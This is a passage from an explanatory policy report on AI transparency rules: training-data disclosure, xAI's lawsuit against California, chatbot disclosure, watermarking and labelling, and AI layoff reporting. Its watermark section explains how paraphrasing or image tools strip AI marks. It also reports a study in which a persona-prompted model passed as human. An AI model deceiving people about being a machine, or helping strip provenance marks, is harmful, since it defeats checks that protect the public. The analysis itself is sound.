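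In the first part of the form, the developer names itself and the model and gives the date the model went on the EU market. It ticks a size band for each type of content. For text, the bands are under 1 billion fragments, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The middle band covers a ten-thousandfold range, and models trained on 15 trillion and 100 trillion fragments both fall in the top band. The developer also describes the kinds of content and the languages, and gives the date of the most recent data.

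The second part of the form is about sources:

- Public datasets: the developer names the large ones and describes the rest.
- Private datasets: it states whether it licensed material from copyright owners and describes what it got from other suppliers.
- Web crawling: it names its crawlers, which are programs that collect web pages, and gives the collection period and the kinds of sites. It also lists the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content taken. Small companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.
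- User data: it states whether it trained on people's conversations with its models or on data from its other services.
- Synthetic data: it identifies the AI models that generated the data.
- Other sources: it describes anything not covered above.

In the last part, the developer explains how it respects copyright owners' opt-outs from data mining and how it removes illegal content.

The domain list could be the most useful field for publishers. A developer that crawled 20 million sites would list 2 million of them, probably including most large newspapers. A novelist's personal site would rarely have enough text to be included.

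Models that went on the EU market after August 2, 2025, need a training-data summary from the start, while older models have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

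On August 24, the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

### What the leading developers published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a single statement of about 260 words. Anthropic published a longer statement, which Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* compares with the law item by item.

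| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, partners, users, trainers and researchers, synthetic data | Web pages, outside suppliers, data labelers, consenting users, internal generation |
| Amount | "trillions of tokens" | "billions of tokens" |
| Collection period | About 2018 to the present | Varies by model; refers readers to other documents |
| First use | 2021 | No date |
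| Copyrighted material | Possibly | Possibly |
| Aggregate consumer information | Possibly | Possibly, if the sources contain it |

Anthropic's figure is implausibly low, since Meta used more than 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Johnston checked one of the documents Anthropic refers readers to, the report on its Opus 4.7 model, and found no collection period. OpenAI's date of 2021 is also puzzling, because the company released GPT-3, trained on web text, in 2020. OpenAI may have given a date only for the systems the law covers.

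According to Shen and colleagues, Google published a similarly brief statement for services from advertising to its Gemini models. Google was more direct on one point, admitting that some of its datasets include personal or consumer information.

Anthropic's statement left out much of what the public already knew from lawsuits. Johnston notes that it did not mention the pirated book collections the company had downloaded, or its project to buy and scan printed books. Yet Anthropic's *Model training notice*, a separate page on its website, lists "physical texts" among its examples of training data.

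Johnston also ran the statement through an AI detector, which classified all of it as machine-written. The file's title still contained the word "DRAFT". A chatbot can draft an accurate disclosure only if somebody gives it the facts and checks the result.

An author learns from these statements only that the companies may have used copyrighted work, which she probably assumed. A rival learns almost nothing, because every large developer trains on web pages, purchased data and synthetic data. A safety researcher might want to know whether a developer removed papers on dangerous viruses, but OpenAI wrote only that it uses "a variety of techniques" to make its models perform better. This last gap is partly due to the law, which, as Johnston points out, requires companies to disclose the date they first used a dataset but nothing specific about dangerous material.

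The European summaries are more detailed but have important gaps. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reviewed them in August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most developers named Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, without stating which edition they had used. None listed the websites they had crawled themselves. Mistral, a French company, did not name its crawler, and a site owner needs the name to block it. In its section on illegal content, xAI did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

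### How well companies comply

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a way to grade the European summaries. Two of the lab's researchers developed it with a colleague at Mozilla, which funded the work. They broke the template down into 242 checks, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1 and weighted by importance. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score. One researcher graded each document and another checked the grades.

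In January 2026 they could find only four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss universities) | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik (Polish open project) | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Small teams produced good summaries for the first four models, so cost is not the main obstacle. The data for Apertus and SmolLM3 was already open, and Bria had licensed its data, so their developers had little to hide.

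These scores measure how well a company filled in the form. The researchers counted optional fields as compulsory, so a company could score low without having broken the law. Nobody compared the summaries with the training data, so even a summary with a high score may be false.

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI had published no summaries of their training data by January, although the EU had required such summaries for new models for more than five months. By August 7, five days after the Commission gained the power to fine developers, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries, including some from several of these companies. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80. Some of the increase comes from newly released models and the lab's longer search, but the threat of fines probably persuaded the largest developers to publish.

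It has not led them to reveal much. Of the 64 summaries the lab has graded, it gave 27 a D+ or worse for usefulness, including all those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks should have a summary but don't, 14 of them from Google. Google sometimes publishes a single document for a family of models, so it may consider some of these models covered.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored the overall transparency of 13 companies before California's deadline and European enforcement, when they faced little legal pressure to disclose. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere used 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how companies build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest with 95, while Anthropic got 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. Midjourney and xAI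 tied for last with 14. The researchers had changed many of the indicators, so the drop does not show that companies became that much more secretive. But training data was a weak area in all three editions, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

### xAI's lawsuit against California

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California on December 29, 2025, three days before the deadline. According to AI Law Wiki's *xAI v. Bonta*, the company claims that AB 2013 violates the Constitution by taking its property, compelling it to speak and being too vague. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement while the case continued.

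American law treats trade secrets as property. In California, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. In its complaint, xAI calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". A 2002 precedent helps the company. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. A list of training sources is similar to an ingredient list, because a rival could use either one to copy a successful product.

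California's best answer is that a company can give a high-level summary of its training data without revealing its secrets. xAI has posted a statement that Johnston describes as vague, like OpenAI's. If that statement satisfies the law, xAI has probably lost no secrets.

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on March 4, 2026. He accepted that xAI could sue, because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against the company. But he found xAI's property claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. The company needed to show that the particular information it would have to publish was a trade secret.

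In compelled-speech cases, courts usually let a state require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. They are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion. In 2024 Musk's social media company won an appeal against another California law, which made platforms report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024) found that the company's challenge was likely to succeed. AB 2013 is easier to defend because the size of a dataset is a fact, while people disagree about what counts as hate speech.

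The company can still argue that a website notice about datasets is not advertising and that consumers have little use for it. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, disagrees, arguing in a brief that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and as citizens (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). This is a good argument for informative disclosures, but it only weakly supports the statements companies have posted.

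According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), Bernal wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". A company must ordinarily show that it is likely to win to get an injunction, so the ruling leaves the main questions open. The judge only declined to block AB 2013 for now, although AI Law Wiki describes the ruling as upholding it. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where supporters of the law filed briefs in July. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

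California will probably defeat xAI's property claim if it insists that a vague summary is enough, but the law will then achieve little. Demanding the names of suppliers and the proportions of different materials would tell the public more, but it would also make xAI's claim much stronger.

### Privacy, bias and contaminated tests

Supporters want disclosure for reasons besides copyright. The table, adapted from an analysis by Shen and colleagues, matches several of these aims with the information each requires.

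| Aim | What people need | What the two laws provide |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a model trained on your personal data | A search of the data for your name or documents | A general statement about personal data |
| Check that the data represent the people a system will serve | A large random sample, or all the data | Types of content, and in Europe the languages |
| Check that test questions were not in the training data | A search for the questions | A general account of how the developer processed the data |
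| Learn how the people who label data are treated | Details of who they are and what they earn | Almost nothing |

Contaminated tests matter for safety as well as marketing. The questions and ideal answers for a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests may already be on the web. A model trained on those pages might pass from memory but still comply with dangerous requests that are worded differently. Independent testers could allow for this if they could search the training data for their own questions.

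Disclosure is less useful against bias. A developer can give extra weight to underrepresented groups during training, so readers cannot reliably tell from the makeup of a dataset whether the model is fair. Anyone worried about a hiring system would learn more by giving it applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

A search result is good evidence of what a developer used, but it is not proof. Ken Liu and colleagues showed in 2025 that language models can complete some passages word for word without having trained on them, by piecing together fragments from elsewhere. A search for exact wording can also miss a translation or paraphrase that the developer used.

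More fundamentally, outsiders cannot easily check these disclosures. Shen and colleagues compare them to American food labels. In 1994, regulators found that 48 percent of the products they sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content, and later stopped random checks. A laboratory can at least measure the vitamins in food, but checking a disclosure about an AI model requires access to its training data.

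### Telling a regulator in confidence

One compromise is to have developers give detailed records to a regulator that keeps them secret. The EU's AI Act already does this in part. Besides the public summary, it requires most developers to document where their training data came from and how they selected it, and to give this documentation to the AI Office on request. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give the US Department of Energy similar access to training data. American judges also use this approach in lawsuits, and one let authors suing OpenAI inspect its training data.

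Confidential disclosure to a regulator largely answers the objection about rivals. It also answers most of xAI's property claim, since a trade secret keeps its value if the regulator does not leak it. And officials could check the public summaries against companies' records, which would make it risky to report "billions" when the true figure is in the trillions.

Authors would benefit only if the regulator also answered questions about the data. It could keep a searchable index of each developer's data and let copyright owners, patients or test designers submit their own text. They would learn only whether that text was in the data. A rival might try to work out what a dataset contains by sending thousands of queries, so the regulator would need to limit their number and ask for proof of ownership. This would help authors far more than the current California or EU law does.

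The regulator would also need expert staff and a budget. Shen and colleagues doubt that American agencies have enough AI specialists, and California has not chosen an agency for the job. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the European Commission already faces criticism over the pace and resourcing of its AI Act enforcement. Secrecy would also make it harder for the public to tell whether the regulator was doing its job, so the regulator should at least publish how many summaries it has checked against the data and how many were wrong.

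## Laws that require people to be told when AI is used

Training-data laws cover how a company built its AI, while other laws cover how people use it. The laws on use impose three duties. A company may have to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. A developer or publisher may have to mark AI-generated images, sound or text. An employer may have to report that it replaced workers with AI.

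### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required any company that provides an AI system meant to deal directly with people to design it so that they learn it is AI by the start of the conversation. The duty does not apply when this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, so a website called "AI chat" needs no notice, but a telephone agent with a human voice does. Systems that the law authorizes for investigating crime are also exempt, unless the public uses them to report crimes.

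The EU amended the AI Act in July and postponed its rules on high-risk systems, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out that the amendment did not change the substance of the transparency duties. The maximum fine for breaking them is the same as for the training-data rules, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

American law is patchier. California's 2018 bot law covers only sales and elections. Under the state's newer law on companion chatbots, operators must also remind users known to be minors at least every three hours that they are talking to AI. Steptoe lists several federal bills with similar aims, including the SAFE BOTs Act, which would protect minors, and the Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act, which would require disclosure in calls and texts where AI imitates a person. Both had only been introduced as of February.

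People can no longer rely on their own ability to tell when they are talking to a machine. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat by text with a person and a model for five minutes, then decide which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, judges said it was the person 73 percent of the time.

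Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of disclosure in *Machines vs. Humans*, a field experiment with sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A voice bot sold as much as skilled employees when it did not disclose that it was a machine. Disclosing this at the start of the call reduced purchases by almost 80 percent, and customers rated the bot as less knowledgeable and less caring.

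That result supports the argument from autonomy, that people should be able to choose whether to deal with a machine. Most of the buyers would apparently have decided differently if they had known. But the offer was the same either way, so disclosure may have led some customers to turn down a loan they needed. Still, a company can win those customers back with a better offer, while a deceived customer has no way to correct the mistake. The effect of disclosure may be smaller now that people are used to talking to AI.

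### Marking what AI generates

Article 50 divides the second duty between two groups. Companies that provide generative AI must put a machine-readable mark, which can be invisible, in the images, video, sound and text it produces. The AI Act exempts tools that only help with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input.

Under the EU's AI Act, people who use AI professionally must add a visible label to deepfakes, meaning generated or altered media that someone could mistake for a real person, place or event. Satire and fiction need only a discreet notice. Professional users must also label AI-written text that informs the public on "matters of public interest", as the European Commission puts it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-written article without a label if an editor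 has read it, though the Act does not specify how carefully.

Since August 2, providers have had to mark the output of new AI systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment, gave them until December 2 to do the same for systems already on the market, a deadline that passed this week. A voluntary code sets out ways to comply, and 266 organizations had signed it by November 18, according to the European Commission (2026). The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta but not xAI or Midjourney, which have the same legal duties without the code's guidance.

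California's AI Transparency Act and China's labeling measures cover much of the same ground but assign the work differently.

| | EU, Article 50 | California, SB 942 | China, 2025 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2026 | August 2026 | September 2025 |
| Providers covered | All that serve the EU | Those with over 1 million monthly users | Those that serve the public in China |
| Text included | Yes | No | Yes |
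| Hidden mark | Required | Required | Required |
| Visible label | Professional users add it to deepfakes and some text | Providers must offer it as an option | Providers add it where content could mislead |
| Social media platforms | No separate duty | Must show origin data from January 2027 | Must check posts and label them |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | $5,000 per violation per day | Penalties under existing laws |

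California also requires providers to offer a free tool that anyone can use to check whether an image, video or recording came from their system. It exempts products that consist only of games, films or television not made by users. Starting in 2028, a 2025 amendment will require new cameras and phones to include an option to record where a picture came from. That would help show that a video is genuine when a politician dismisses it as fake.

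China's rules are the most detailed. The height of a written label on an image must be at least 5 percent of the length of the image's shorter side. A generated recording can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm "short-long, short-short", which is Morse code for "AI". Platforms must sort posts into three groups: generated, if the file carries a hidden mark; possibly generated, if there is no mark but the user has declared the post as generated; and suspected, if the platform's own software finds signs of AI. A user can ask for a copy with no visible label but must accept responsibility for labeling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

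The Chinese system catches cases that the other two miss because it also checks posts without a mark. It also gives the authorities a record of who asked for unlabeled material, which could expose a dissident as easily as a fraudster. The watermark that Anthropic adopted for Europe contains nothing that identifies the user.

### Labels on the government's own publications

The *Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act* (2025), or REAL Act, is a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives that would apply only to federal officials, including the president. They would have to attach a plain notice to public material that generative AI created or altered, briefly explaining how AI was used. The bill exempts internal and classified material, small adjustments such as cropping, and routine text that staff have reviewed.

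The bill also exempts posts on a personal account that are unrelated to official duties. In October 2025 President Trump posted an AI-generated video on his own social media account that shows him dropping sludge on protesters from a fighter jet. He would have needed to label it only if it was related to his official duties, and the bill gives no test for deciding that.

An agency that broke the rules would have to retract the material where possible, publish a correction and submit a plan to improve. Employees could face discipline, but there would be no fines, and the White House would audit itself. The definition of generative AI also has a loophole, because it covers systems that create content "non-deterministically", and an engineer can set many models to give the same output every time.

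These faults are easy to fix, and the case for the bill is strong. Its sponsors, the Democrat Bill Foster and the Republican Pete Sessions, argue that Americans should be able to trust what their government publishes. Citizens who are misled by a government agency cannot switch to another one. The bill also avoids the free-speech objections that private companies raise, because the government would be regulating its own speech. It had made no progress by May, according to Congress.wiki, and will lapse on January 3.

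### How a text watermark works, and how editing removes it

A language model writes one fragment of text at a time, and often two words would do equally well, such as "big" and "large". The software normally uses a random number to pick between them. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company now calculates this number from a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and count how often the text matches the result.

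A simplified example shows why length matters. Suppose ordinary text agrees with the key 50 percent of the time by luck, and watermarked text 60 percent of the time, because many words leave no real choice. For a text of *n* fragments, the watermark adds 0.1*n* agreements on average, while luck typically moves the count by about 0.5√*n*. The strength of the evidence is the first number divided by the second:

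0.1*n* ÷ 0.5√*n* = 0.2√*n*

| Length in fragments | Strength | Chance that ordinary text scores as high |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.0 | 1 in 6 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 1 in 430 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | Less than 1 in a billion |

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European code's drafters set the threshold for marking text at 200 fragments, or about 150 words. Most text-message scams, such as "Mum, I've lost my phone, can you send money?", are far too short to meet it.

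Editing weakens the mark faster than one might expect, because changing a word also spoils the calculation for the next few. If the software looks back over four fragments, each check depends on five in a row. When someone replaces 10 percent of the fragments at random, the share of checks that survive is:

0.9⁵ ≈ 59 percent

For a text of 1,000 fragments, the strength falls from 6.3 to 3.7, which is still good evidence. If someone replaces 30 percent of the fragments, only 17 percent of the checks survive and the strength drops to about 1.1, which would often happen by chance. A second AI model without a watermark would make that many changes in seconds if asked to paraphrase the text.

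Even an intact watermark shows only that Claude probably wrote or edited the text. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. It also cannot detect text from other companies' models, which use other keys. Google DeepMind tested its version of the method on live Gemini traffic and found no significant difference in users' ratings. This is evidence against the claim some critics made to Euractiv that the method must make writing worse because it influences word choice.

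### Records attached to files

Images and recordings can also carry a provenance record, a signed note about where the file came from. Under the main standard, C2PA, the AI company's software computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and if someone has altered the file since it was signed, the file and the fingerprint no longer match.

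The seal reveals tampering, but the sealed note is easy to remove. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many platforms discard it when they process uploads. In October 2025 Washington Post reporters uploaded an AI-generated video with a valid note to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a description they had to open.

A watermark in the pixels survives copying better, because a screenshot copies the pixels too. But researchers at the University of Waterloo released a tool in 2025 that removed such watermarks from images more than half the time, without information about how they worked. People who run open-weight models can avoid watermarks even more easily. Early users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could turn off its watermark by deleting one line of code.

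A mark is therefore decent evidence that AI made something. But labels could do harm if people forget that a missing mark is almost no evidence that a person made it.

### Whether labels change what people believe

Across several experiments, AI labels have affected whether people believe a story more than whether it persuades them. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines that carried either no label or one stating that AI had written them. The label made people think a headline less accurate and made them less willing to share it, about a third as much as a label reading "false" did. The effect was the same for true and false headlines, including true ones that people had written. Participants assumed that "AI-generated" meant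 no human had been involved.

Labeling a political argument as AI-written does not seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. They told some that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The arguments moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference even though nearly everyone believed it. This is reasonable, since the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it, but it means that labels will not protect voters from persuasive AI.

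Deepfakes are more worrying, because a video serves as evidence rather than argument. In three experiments, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) showed about 670 people a fake video of someone admitting to wrongdoing. Warnings that the video was a deepfake reduced its influence, but many viewers, including some who believed the warning, still relied on the video when judging the person. A warning is better than nothing, but deleting the video would be better.

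Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2025) surveyed over 1,300 people in the United States and the EU for *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*. When some images carried AI labels, people found false claims more credible if they came with an unlabeled, human-made picture. Labeling AI images can therefore make a false caption on an old photograph more believable.

An earlier experiment on fact-checkers' warnings gives an idea of the possible size. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that people with no warnings would consider sharing 29.8 percent of false headlines. When some false headlines carried warnings, the figure was 16.1 percent for those and 36.2 percent for the false ones left unmarked. The warnings prevented 13.7 points of sharing on each marked headline and added 6.4 on each unmarked one. They would reduce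 sharing overall only if they covered at least about a third of the false headlines:

6.4 ÷ (13.7 + 6.4) ≈ 32 percent

AI labels may do less good and less harm, but the same logic applies. A labeling law helps if it catches most deepfakes, but it could make things worse if it catches only those made by careful, law-abiding users.

### What honest users pay

People who disclose that they used AI lose other people's trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, 2025) reported 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16 percent less when he disclosed using AI for grading. Investors trusted a company 18 percent less when it disclosed AI in its advertising, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20 percent less. Careful wording, such as adding that a human had checked the work, did not remove the effect. But trust fell even further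 when someone else exposed the AI use, so hiding it is risky, and good detection would make it less attractive.

The loss is unfair when a label implies that AI did more than it did. In 2024 Meta put its "Made with AI" label on real photographs that photographers had only retouched, then changed the wording to "AI info" after complaints. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press release written by a person could likewise carry an AI mark if staff used Claude to clean it up or translate it. Anthropic replies that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words to detect, but a translation is fully marked because Claude chooses every word. A detector therefore couldn't distinguish a paper that a Polish scientist wrote herself and had Claude translate into English from one that Claude wrote entirely.

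Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it has no reliable way to limit the marks to Europe, so users cannot avoid them by moving. They also cannot turn the marks off, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*.

Labels also become less useful as they become more common. Californian businesses post so many legally required warnings about cancer-causing chemicals that most people ignore them. If nearly every email and advertisement involves some AI, readers will learn nothing from a label on all of them. This is a good reason to limit visible labels to material that could deceive someone, as Article 50 mostly does. But the federal AI Labeling Act would require them on AI-generated images, video and sound in general, according to the Office of Senator John Curtis' *Bill would require clear labels on AI-made content*.

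The sponsors of that bill emphasize fraud, including scam calls in the cloned voice of a relative, but criminals will not label their calls. In 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues, and no labeling law would have warned him. Requiring AI tools to mark their output helps against fraud only when criminals use mainstream tools and a bank or platform checks for the marks. A penalty for impersonation, or a second phone call before a large transfer, would do more to prevent fraud.

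In the United States, a badly drafted labelling requirement can also be unconstitutional, even though courts are fairly tolerant of purely factual disclosures. In 2024 a federal judge blocked a California law that required political parodies to carry a notice in type as large as the largest text on the screen. In one satirist's video, the notice would have filled the whole screen.

The evidence is strongest for telling people that they are talking to a machine when it is used to get their money or win their trust. People often cannot tell, they act very differently when they know, and one sentence at the start of a call is enough to inform them. The next strongest case is for labelling realistic fakes of real people, because labels reduce belief in them somewhat and honest users rarely need such fakes to pass as real. The case is weakest for labelling ordinary text, because the labels barely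 affect how persuasive it is, they are easy to remove, and they do the most harm to people who used AI openly and harmlessly.

### Reporting jobs lost to AI

The third duty is mainly meant to inform governments. In March 2025 New York became the first state to ask about AI in its layoff notices, which large employers must generally file 90 days before mass layoffs. The form has a box for "technological innovation or automation", and an employer who ticks it must name the technology. About a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had blamed AI, according to the National Law Review (2026). HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) names Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley among the companies.

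Public announcements give a very different picture. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of all cuts, according to Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. The count for the same months of 2025, closer to the period of the New York notices, was 54,694, about 5 percent of the total. If one company in twenty had cut jobs because of AI and all had answered honestly, the chance that none of 160 would tick the box is:

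0.95¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.03 percent

So either the notices understate AI's role or the announcements overstate it, and probably both. A chief executive who credits AI for job cuts looks modern to investors, but a company that does the same on a state form risks angry headlines for no benefit. Many managers may also not know whether AI was the cause. If a bank introduces AI, loses a big client and merges two departments in the same year, its managers cannot easily tell which of these led to a particular clerk losing her job.

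The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, would require listed companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off or hired because of AI, how many they were retraining, and how many vacant positions they had decided not to fill. The Labor Department would decide which private companies must also report, and would have to publish the results within 60 days of the quarter's end. Three House members introduced a version in June.

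Counting unfilled positions is an improvement. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 call center workers leave in a normal year, and AI takes over their calls. The company has cut 30% of its call center jobs without laying anyone off, so New York's form wouldn't record the cut.

But the bill would give employers even more reason to report zero. It would count only changes "substantially due" to AI, a stricter test than New York's, under which automation need only have contributed. It has no penalty for a false or missing report. It would also require the government to publish the underlying data and would offer confidentiality only to private companies, so a listed company could expect the press to report its figure.

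States are trying other versions. California's SB 951, signed on September 30, will require employers to disclose in layoff notices when AI is responsible, starting in July 2027, and the state will publish quarterly totals. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law leaves existing penalties unchanged. Connecticut's rule took effect in October. New York's legislature has passed a bill that would make listed companies and those with more than 50 employees report annually on jobs and hours lost or gained through AI. Governor Hochul had not signed it by late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

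All of these laws depend on employers' accounts of why they cut jobs. Governments would learn more by asking for facts that employers can count and auditors can check, such as which tasks they have handed to AI, when they did so, and how many people they employ in each occupation. Economists could then compare companies that adopted AI early with similar ones that did not. The Senate bill would let the Labor Department add questions to its existing surveys and request other information, so it could collect these facts without another law.
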